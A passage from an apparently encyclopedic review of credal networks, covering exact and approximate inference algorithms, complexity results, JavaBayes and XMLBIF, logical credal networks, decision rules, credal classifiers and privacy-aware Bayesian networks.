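The improvement from A/R+ depends on the measure. On random networks with three-valued variables and two vertices per set, it reduced the mean relative error of one upper probability from 0.38 to 0.03. For a different query on the same graph, the average interval width fell only from 0.47 to 0.39. On problems with 3²¹ (about 10 billion) combinations, branch-and-bound took an average of 395 seconds with Tessem's bounds and 17 seconds with A/R+. It solved the 4¹⁸ network almost instantly and could usually handle polytrees of up to ten variables.

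### Optimisation programs

In 2004, de Campos and Cozman instead used general optimisation software. The probability P(a, e) is a multilinear function of the local probabilities, meaning that it is linear in each when we hold the others fixed. Because the full expression has exponentially many terms, they ran variable elimination symbolically, so that each intermediate table becomes a set of new unknowns with its own equations. This method works directly with constraints on probabilities, which helps when a short list of constraints defines a set with a huge number of vertices. However, according to Mauá and Cozman, multilinear solvers remain slow and numerically unstable.

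In *Inference in Credal Networks Through Integer Programming*, de Campos and Cozman (2007) replaced the multilinear program with one that uses only linear constraints and yes-or-no variables. They first arrange the elimination so that every product has just two factors, one of which is a local probability from the network. They write that probability as a choice among its vertices, using variables b that are 0 or 1. This leaves products r × b, where r lies between 0 and 1. A new variable t can replace each product if it satisfies

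0 ≤ t ≤ b  and  r − 1 + b ≤ t ≤ r.

When b = 0 the first condition forces t to be 0, and when b = 1 the second forces it to equal r.

They tested the method on twenty random polytrees with three-valued variables and at most three vertices per local set. Solution times ranged from 0.187 to 1,095 seconds. All ten networks with 50 variables took about a minute or less, while five of the ten with 100 variables took nearly five minutes or more. Only 15 to 28 variables in each network were relevant to the query, so the problems were smaller than the network sizes suggest, though still well beyond the ten-variable polytrees of 2003. Among networks with loops, a dense one with ten binary variables needed 120 yes-or-no variables, and the 37-variable Alarm network needed 161 or 322, depending on the number of vertices. They judged these numbers too high to process.

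### The 2U algorithm and its loopy version

Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon's 2U algorithm (1998) computes exact bounds in polynomial time when the graph is a polytree and every variable is binary. It extends Judea Pearl's method for Bayesian networks, in which neighbouring nodes exchange messages that summarise the evidence on their side of the graph. For a binary variable, each message can be a single number, so the set of possible messages is an interval and only its two ends matter. When a variable has three or more values, the set can have many corners, and their number can grow at every step.

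In the small example with Z=1 observed, the message from Z to Y is the ratio P(Z=1 | Y=1) / P(Z=1 | Y=0), which lies between 0.7/0.6 and 0.9/0.4. Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds of Y=1, which are 4 to 1, gives new odds between 14/3 and 9, matching the probabilities 14/17 and 0.9 found earlier. Da Rocha and Cozman showed that separable variable elimination is also exact and polynomial on binary polytrees, which gave a simpler derivation of the result.

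Jaime Ide and Cozman extended the idea to binary networks with loops in 2008. Their loopy 2U algorithm passes interval messages around the graph until they converge. The corresponding method for Bayesian networks is often accurate, but loopy 2U is not guaranteed to converge or to give correct intervals. Another of their algorithms, IPE, cuts edges until a polytree remains, then applies 2U, which can produce outer bounds. Other researchers later extended loopy 2U to variables with more than two values by replacing each with a cluster of binary ones.

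### Which methods still lead

The strongest general method in the 2020 survey for credal sets given as lists of vertices comes from Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2012), a paper Cozman did not co-write. It uses variable elimination with pairs of tables (p, q), where p tracks the probability that the evidence occurs and the query is false, and q the probability that both occur. For an upper bound, it discards a pair if another has a p at least as small and a q at least as large. In the small example, with Z=1 observed and Y=1 as the query, the four pairs are (0.08, 0.56), (0.08, 0.72), (0.12, 0.56) and (0.12, 0.72). The second pair has the smallest p and the largest q, so the upper bound is q / (p + q) = 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9.

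If we also discard pairs that are only slightly worse in one respect, the same algorithm becomes an approximation scheme. The user chooses a maximum error ε, and the running time is polynomial in the size of the network and in 1/ε, as long as the treewidth and the number of values per variable stay below fixed limits. In practice, the constants are so large that the approximate version performs about as well as the exact one.

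This algorithm outperformed the 2007 integer program on a large collection of synthetic problems. Mauá and Cozman acknowledge that the integer program has not produced leading results and include it mainly for its ideas. In preliminary experiments, an approximate linear programming search by Antonucci and colleagues (2013) was more accurate than the multi-valued version of loopy 2U and an earlier local search by da Rocha, Cozman and de Campos. The 2013 search optimises all the local distributions of one variable at a time and holds the rest fixed, much as the 2003 search did with single credal sets. Multilinear programming remains useful when constraints are the natural way to describe the credal sets, and A/R+ can speed it up by supplying bounds.

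### How hard the problem is

Complexity theorists usually study yes-or-no questions, in this case whether the upper probability of the query, given the evidence, exceeds some number γ. The table covers networks whose local distributions or vertices are listed explicitly. A "hard" problem is at least as difficult as every problem in the named class, and a "complete" one also belongs to the class.

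| Network | Strong extension | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, any graph | PP-complete | same problem |
| Credal network, any graph | NP^PP-complete | NP^PP-hard |
| Credal network, bounded treewidth | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Polytree, binary variables | polynomial | no polynomial algorithm known in 2013 |
| Tree, variables with three or more values | NP-hard | polynomial |
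| Hidden Markov model, predicting the last state | polynomial | polynomial |

- **Polynomial** problems have algorithms whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.
- **NP** contains problems for which we can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one may take much longer.
- **PP** is about counting: do more than half of the possible cases satisfy some condition? Inference in a Bayesian network belongs here because a probability adds up many cases.
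- **NP^PP** combines the two. One has to find a solution, and merely checking a candidate requires a counting problem.

In a general credal network, it is hard both to search for the right combination of vertices and to check a given combination, which requires inference in the resulting Bayesian network. Bounding the treewidth makes checking easy, but the search remains hard, so the problem's complexity drops to NP-complete. If the number of values per variable is also bounded, the probability bounds can be approximated in polynomial time to any fixed precision. This is the case for a tree of three-valued variables, even though solving it exactly is hard.

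Mauá and Cozman call the first proofs of such results sketchy and sometimes flawed, and credit de Campos and Cozman (2005) with the first thorough analysis. The 2002 proof by da Rocha and Cozman that computing bounds in polytrees is NP-hard has a problem. It starts from subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target L. Each number s becomes a variable whose credal set has two vertices, one assigning probability 1 to the value 0 and the other assigning probability 1 to s. Further variables add these up, so the upper probability that the total equals L is 1 if a suitable subset exists. But each variable needs a value for every whole number up to the sum of the list. Subset-sum is hard only when the numbers are very large, which makes the probability tables exponentially large.

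The conclusion was still correct. In *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks*, Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2013) proved that inference is NP-hard even on trees. They encoded the numbers of a similar problem in the probabilities instead, so three values per variable were enough.

### What epistemic irrelevance changes

The choice of independence concept matters most for computation in trees. In 2010, de Cooman and colleagues gave a polynomial algorithm for trees under epistemic irrelevance, with any number of values per variable. Since irrelevance lets a local distribution vary with the nondescendants, the algorithm can choose the best local distribution separately at each step. Under strong independence, it would have to use the same choice in every term of the sum.

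This freedom makes the bounds wider. Mauá and colleagues compute the lowest probability that two variables are equal, using the intervals for X and Y from the previous section's table. It is 1/2 under the strong extension and 5/11 under epistemic irrelevance. The value 5/11 comes from the extreme point whose probabilities are in elevenths.

Their second example has a larger gap. X₁ and X₂ are hidden states, with X₁ pointing to X₂. X₄ is a reading of X₁, and X₃ of X₂. The lower probability that X₄ is 0, given that X₃ is 0, is 4/7 (about 0.57) under strong independence and 13/28 (about 0.46) under irrelevance. The irrelevance-based joint set contains the strong extension, so the fast tree algorithm gives safe outer bounds for the strong extension, though they may be as loose as in this example.

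The two concepts give the same probability bounds when the query is the last state of a hidden Markov model and the evidence consists of earlier readings. Mauá and colleagues used this to show that such predictions can be computed in polynomial time under strong independence as well.

Researchers are still looking for outer bounds that are quick to compute. *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (2025) studies chains X₁ → … → Xₖ and represents probability intervals by mass functions, which in Dempster-Shafer theory assign weight to sets of values as well as to single values. Some intervals match no mass function. For example, if each of three values has a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, the upper bounds are too low, and the method has to raise them by 0.2 in total. For a chain without evidence, the 2013 prediction result already gives exact bounds in polynomial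 time, so the approach would be more useful if it could be extended to graphs where exact inference is hard.

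## Software, modelling languages and use in AI systems

While at Carnegie Mellon, Cozman also wrote JavaBayes, a free program for drawing Bayesian networks and computing with them. It runs on any computer with a Java virtual machine. A user can replace a variable's exact distribution with a credal set and ask for probability bounds.

### JavaBayes and the car that won't start

In his 1997 paper, Cozman demonstrates JavaBayes on a 17-variable network for diagnosing a car, and makes two variables imprecise. The battery's age has the same contaminated set as the factory example, so the probability that the battery is old lies between 0.6 and 0.8. The lights work with a probability between 0.8 and about 0.94 if battery power is good, and never if it is poor. Given that the car does not start, JavaBayes computes a probability between 0.7037 and 0.7297 for the first state of BatteryPower, which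 Cozman's table lists as "good".

An input interval 0.2 wide produced an answer only 0.026 wide. The battery is probably good whichever figure for its age is right, so the user has no reason to collect better ones for this question. Nobody has looked at the lights, so they drop out of the sum and don't affect the answer if no other variable depends on them. But the interval reflects only the doubts that the user entered. If an exact number elsewhere in the network is wrong, the correct answer may lie outside the interval.

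Contaminating the whole joint distribution can guard against this. Cozman calls the result a global model and names four kinds of perturbation for which bounds are no harder to compute than ordinary Bayesian network answers. The intervals can be very wide, however. Suppose an arbitrary joint distribution gets a weight of 0.1, and the evidence has probability 0.01 under the original distribution. Given the evidence, the lower probability of any uncertain event is then at most 0.009 / 0.109, or about 0.08, and its upper probability is at least 0.1 / 0.109, or about 0.92. Cozman left open whether global models would be useful in practice.

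JavaBayes no longer appears to be maintained. SIPTA's *Software tools for Imprecise Probabilities* lists many abandoned packages but not JavaBayes. The source code of version 0.346.1 is still available on OSDN as a download attached to jBNC, a toolkit for Bayesian network classifiers. Newer programs on SIPTA's list include aGrUM, a C++ library with a Python interface, and Crema, a Java library with exact and approximate algorithms for credal networks.

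### The XMLBIF file format

Researchers who wanted to compare results needed a way to move networks between programs. An early proposal, the Bayesian Network Interchange Format (BNIF), had little success. Bruce D'Ambrosio (1998), reporting on a conference panel that year, blamed a lack of interest and the information lost in translation. On the same panel, Cozman and David Hovell suggested using XML, a general markup language, to publish self-describing formats instead of agreeing on a fixed standard.

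*The Interchange Format for Bayesian Networks* simplified BNIF so that programmers could easily write software to read it. Cozman, Marek Druzdzel and Daniel Garcia published the XML version, XMLBIF 0.3, in 1998. A file lists each variable's possible values, then its parents and a table of conditional probabilities. The format covers only discrete variables, so a modeller has to divide a quantity such as temperature into ranges. Each table entry is a single number, as in a Bayesian network, and Crema uses a different format for credal networks.

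Despite its limits, the XMLBIF format has outlasted JavaBayes. The documentation for KNIME, a data analysis platform, describes a component from the machine learning package Weka that reads version 0.3. aGrUM and the Bayesian network program UnBBayes also support the format.

### Specifying a network with logic

Tables become unwieldy when variables have many parents. Mauá and Cozman complain in their survey that most credal network packages still ask for lists of inequalities or vertices, while Bayesian network researchers have developed many specification languages. They illustrate an alternative with the Yugoslavia network:

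regime change = assassination or (coup and not inhibitor),  with P(inhibitor) between 0.9 and 1.

The inhibitor is an extra variable for whatever might stop a coup from succeeding. The modeller supplies only one interval, and the formula then fixes all four conditional probabilities of a regime change. The probability is 1 after an assassination, with or without a coup, 0 if neither happens, and between 0 and 0.1 after a coup alone.

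In *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages* (2016), Cozman and Mauá studied Bayesian networks in which each yes-or-no variable either has its own stated probability or is equivalent to a logical formula about other variables. The difficulty of inference depends on which logical operations the specification language allows, and even allowing negation can make a difference. They extended the framework to credal sets in *On the Complexity of Propositional and Relational Credal Networks* (2015).

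A relational language adds rules about whole populations. For example, one rule might relate every person's infection to the infections of their contacts. To compute with this rule, a program usually expands it into separate variables for each person and each pair of people, so a short specification can produce a very large network. With 100 people, there are 10,000 possible contacts.

*Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012), which Cozman co-wrote, identifies a case where this is manageable. If the expanded network is a binary polytree with separately specified credal sets, fast exact methods such as 2U apply. The graph can also contain loops if all probabilities inside the looped parts are exact and those parts connect to the rest of the network as in a polytree. Inference is then essentially as hard as in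 a Bayesian network with the same graph. The difficulty of inference therefore depends on where the imprecise probabilities are, as well as on how many there are.

Probabilistic answer set programming, the language that Cozman advocated in 2019, allows rules that leave an outcome undecided. Suppose a committee hires candidate A unless its vote is tied, which happens with probability 0.4. Two further rules apply to a tie: hire A if B is not hired, and hire B if A is not hired. Either outcome satisfies these rules. Although the probability of a tie is precise, the rules do not determine how to divide it between the two outcomes. The program's credal set therefore contains every possible division, and the probability that A is hired ranges from 0.6 to 1.

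### Logical credal networks

Cozman's recent work with IBM researchers uses another logical language, which Marinescu, Qian and colleagues introduced without him in *Logical Credal Networks* (2022). Sentences in this language put lower and upper bounds on the probability of a formula, or of one formula given another. In an example from *Abductive Reasoning in Logical Credal Networks* (Marinescu, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a smoker has bronchitis or cancer with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2. An expert can state these bounds without giving a separate probability for each disease.

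Logical credal networks can contain cycles, so they need a generalised Markov condition. *Markov Conditions and Factorization in Logical Credal Networks* (2023), a paper from Cozman's centre C4AI, compares several versions of it.

The 2024 paper, which Cozman co-wrote, deals with finding the best explanation of some evidence. In a Bayesian network, this is the most probable assignment of values to the unobserved variables. With a credal set, one can choose either the assignment with the highest upper probability (maximax) or the one with the highest lower probability (maximin). In the paper's small medical network, for a non-smoker with a positive X-ray, the highest upper probability is 0.7 and the highest lower probability is about 0.00000001. The language allows experts to leave a lot out, which can make the bounds almost useless. Here, the sentences put so few limits on non-smokers that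 no explanation has a lower probability meaningfully above zero.

Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, since it needs an unknown for every combination of truth values and adds nonlinear constraints for independence. On random polytree-shaped networks with eight propositions, exhaustive search solved only four of ten problems within two hours, and with ten propositions it solved none. An approximate message-passing method solved all ten problems with 70 propositions, in 79 seconds on average, but it treats the propositions in an explanation as independent and does not guarantee the best answer. On networks with ten propositions, searches that started from its answer almost always found a better one.

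Marinescu and colleagues also propose using these networks to check the factual accuracy of a language model's answer. They split the answer into claims and retrieve relevant passages from a source such as Wikipedia. Language classifiers then estimate how likely each passage is to support or contradict a claim or another passage. Disagreement between classifiers gives lower and upper bounds on these probabilities. The accuracy score is the share of claims that are true in the maximax explanation.

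In the experiment, each claim had two passages. Exhaustive search took 57 seconds on average for two claims and ran out of time for four. Message passing handled 100 claims (300 propositions) in about half an hour. The links and probability bounds were random, so the experiment measured speed but not whether the method catches false claims. The score also labels every claim true or false. Considered alone, a claim with a probability between 0.2 and 0.9 counts as true because its upper probability of being true, 0.9, is higher than its upper probability of being false, 0.8, and a user who sees only the score would not know how weak the evidence was.

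The group's 2023 paper *Credal Marginal MAP* studied partial explanations in ordinary credal networks. In *Branch and Bound Search for Exact MAP Inference in Credal Networks*, Marinescu, Cozman and colleagues (2026) developed exact maximax and maximin searches for complete explanations. The searches split a problem into independent parts and discard branches that cannot contain the best answer, which allows them to handle large networks.

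### From bounds to decisions

Maximin is one of several rules for acting on a credal set. Suppose that a mechanic thinks the probability that a car's battery is at fault lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and that otherwise the starter is to blame. The options have these values:

| Option | Battery at fault | Starter at fault | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the battery | 10 | 0 | 4 to 6 |
| Replace the starter | 0 | 10 | 4 to 6 |
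| Tow the car to a dealer | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

- **Maximin** chooses the option with the highest lower expected value, so the mechanic tows the car.
- **Maximality** rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the credal set. It rejects doing nothing and keeps the other three.
- **E-admissibility**, which comes from Levi, keeps an option if it is best under at least one distribution. It keeps the two repairs but rejects towing, because for any single probability the better repair is worth at least 5.

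Maximin therefore picks an option that is not optimal under any single distribution. Someone who wants protection against the worst case may accept this, while someone who believes one of the distributions is correct may find it odd. The other two rules can leave several options, in which case the final choice requires a person or a further rule.

The rules also differ in whether convexity matters. If towing were worth 5.5, it would be the best option at a probability of 0.5 but not at 0.4 or 0.6, so it would be E-admissible only if the credal set included points between its vertices. For maximality, checking the vertices is enough. Mauá and Cozman prove this when the options are possible values of the unobserved variables. A value z* is maximal if, for every other value z, the smallest difference P(z | evidence) − P(z* | evidence) over the vertices is zero or less. They add that few decision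 criteria have been adequately studied and that the complexity of most is unknown.

### Classifiers that give several answers

All of this assumes that someone has supplied the intervals. In 1997, Cozman described methods for eliciting credal sets from experts as perhaps the most important problem still to address. One way around it is to learn the intervals from data with Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model. If a value occurs n times in N records, its probability interval is

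n / (N + S)  to  (n + S) / (N + S),

where S is a positive number that sets the degree of caution. It acts like S extra records whose values we don't know. If three out of four batteries are old and S = 1, the interval is 0.6 to 0.8, exactly the one in Cozman's car example. With 300 out of 400, it shrinks to about 0.748 to 0.751.

The naive credal classifier assumes that an object's features are independent given its class, and it learns probability intervals instead of exact probabilities. JNCC2, an implementation by Giorgio Corani and Marco Zaffalon on SIPTA's list, discards a class when its upper probability is below another class's lower probability, and returns all the remaining classes.

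Suppose the classifier has no features to use and S = 2. If three out of five parts are sound, the interval for "sound" is 0.43 to 0.71 and the interval for "faulty" is 0.29 to 0.57. They overlap, so the classifier returns both labels. If 300 out of 500 parts are sound, the intervals are about 0.598 to 0.602 and 0.398 to 0.402, so it returns only "sound".

The main benefit of credal sets for an AI system is that they separate lack of knowledge from chance. The width of the probability interval shows how limited the system's information is, and its position shows how much chance would remain even with plenty of data. A single frequency doesn't make this distinction. If the observed frequency is 0.6 in two cases, no threshold on that number can make the system answer in one and withhold an answer in the other.

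A classifier that always returned every label would never be wrong, so researchers need a score that penalises extra labels. Under discounted accuracy, a set of k labels that includes the true one scores 1/k, which is what a random pick from the set would score on average. Suppose that a credal and a precise classifier agree whenever the credal one returns a single label. The credal classifier can then score higher only if, in the remaining cases, the precise one does worse than random picks from the credal one's label sets. SIPTA's *Software for credal classification* describes a newer package, Weka-IP, that also computes scores based on a user's utilities.

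Most applications come from other researchers. Mauá and Cozman's survey describes how Mauá and colleagues used credal versions of hidden Markov models to recognise Japanese phonemes and human actions, complete text on smart televisions and tag parts of speech. In all four tasks, the credal models had better discounted accuracy than precise ones and distinguished easy cases from hard ones. The survey also reports that Antonucci and Corani's credal classifier for objects with several labels accurately identified cases where its precise counterpart performed poorly.

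Mattei, Antonucci, Mauá and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern with noisy images of seven-segment displays, the kind used in digital clocks. Only some combinations of lit segments form digits, and their credal models can use this as a logical constraint. The models separated easy images from hard ones and outperformed generative models that could not handle such constraints.

### Neural networks and privacy

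Researchers have recently applied the same idea to neural networks. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) trains an ensemble of models to different levels of fit, measured relative to the best-fitting model, and forms a credal set from their predictions. One test case is ChaosNLI, a dataset in which people often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The credal set is meant to contain the distribution of human answers. Allowing poorer fits enlarges the set, which makes it more likely to contain that distribution but makes the prediction less informative.

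The paper cites Cozman's "Credal networks" (2000) for the common assumption that credal sets are closed and convex. It uses the general theory of credal sets rather than his results on independence or inference, since its method has no graph of variables and no Markov condition.

Credal networks appear in *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (Rocchi, Stella and Cassio de Campos, 2025). If a hospital publishes a Bayesian network learned from patient records, an attacker may be able to work out whether a particular person was among the patients. The attacker compares how probable that person's data are under the published network and under a network learned from other, public records. A much higher probability under the published network suggests that the person was in the hospital's data.

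The usual defence adds random noise to the probabilities, which can make the answers wrong without anyone noticing. Rocchi and colleagues publish intervals instead. The bounds always contain the original network's answer, although they may be too wide to support any conclusion. The method uses the strong extension of a separately specified network, and Rocchi and colleagues cite de Campos and Cozman among the sources of algorithms for computing bounds. The method therefore builds on Cozman's work much more directly than the neural network research does.

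Rocchi and colleagues assume the attacker, who no longer has exact probabilities, chooses the member of the credal set that best fits the public records. They prove that, for large samples and a fixed rate of false accusations, this attack detects no more patients than an attack on the exact network. They also simulated attacks on networks of 10 to 50 variables, with 1,250 people in the private data and 2,500 in the attacker's. The credal networks were at least as private as the exact networks in every setting and more private in most. Increasing S from 1 to 100 improved privacy, but increasing it to 1,000 brought no further benefit.

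They warn that someone who knows S can recover the original network from these intervals, but the attacker doesn't need S. In the battery example, the published intervals would be 0.6 to 0.8 for old and 0.2 to 0.4 for new. Dividing the lower bounds, 0.6 and 0.2, by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25, the exact frequencies in the data. This works for any S because the lower bounds are always proportional to the counts. The simulations do not include this attack, so they show protection only against someone who does not recognise how the intervals were made.
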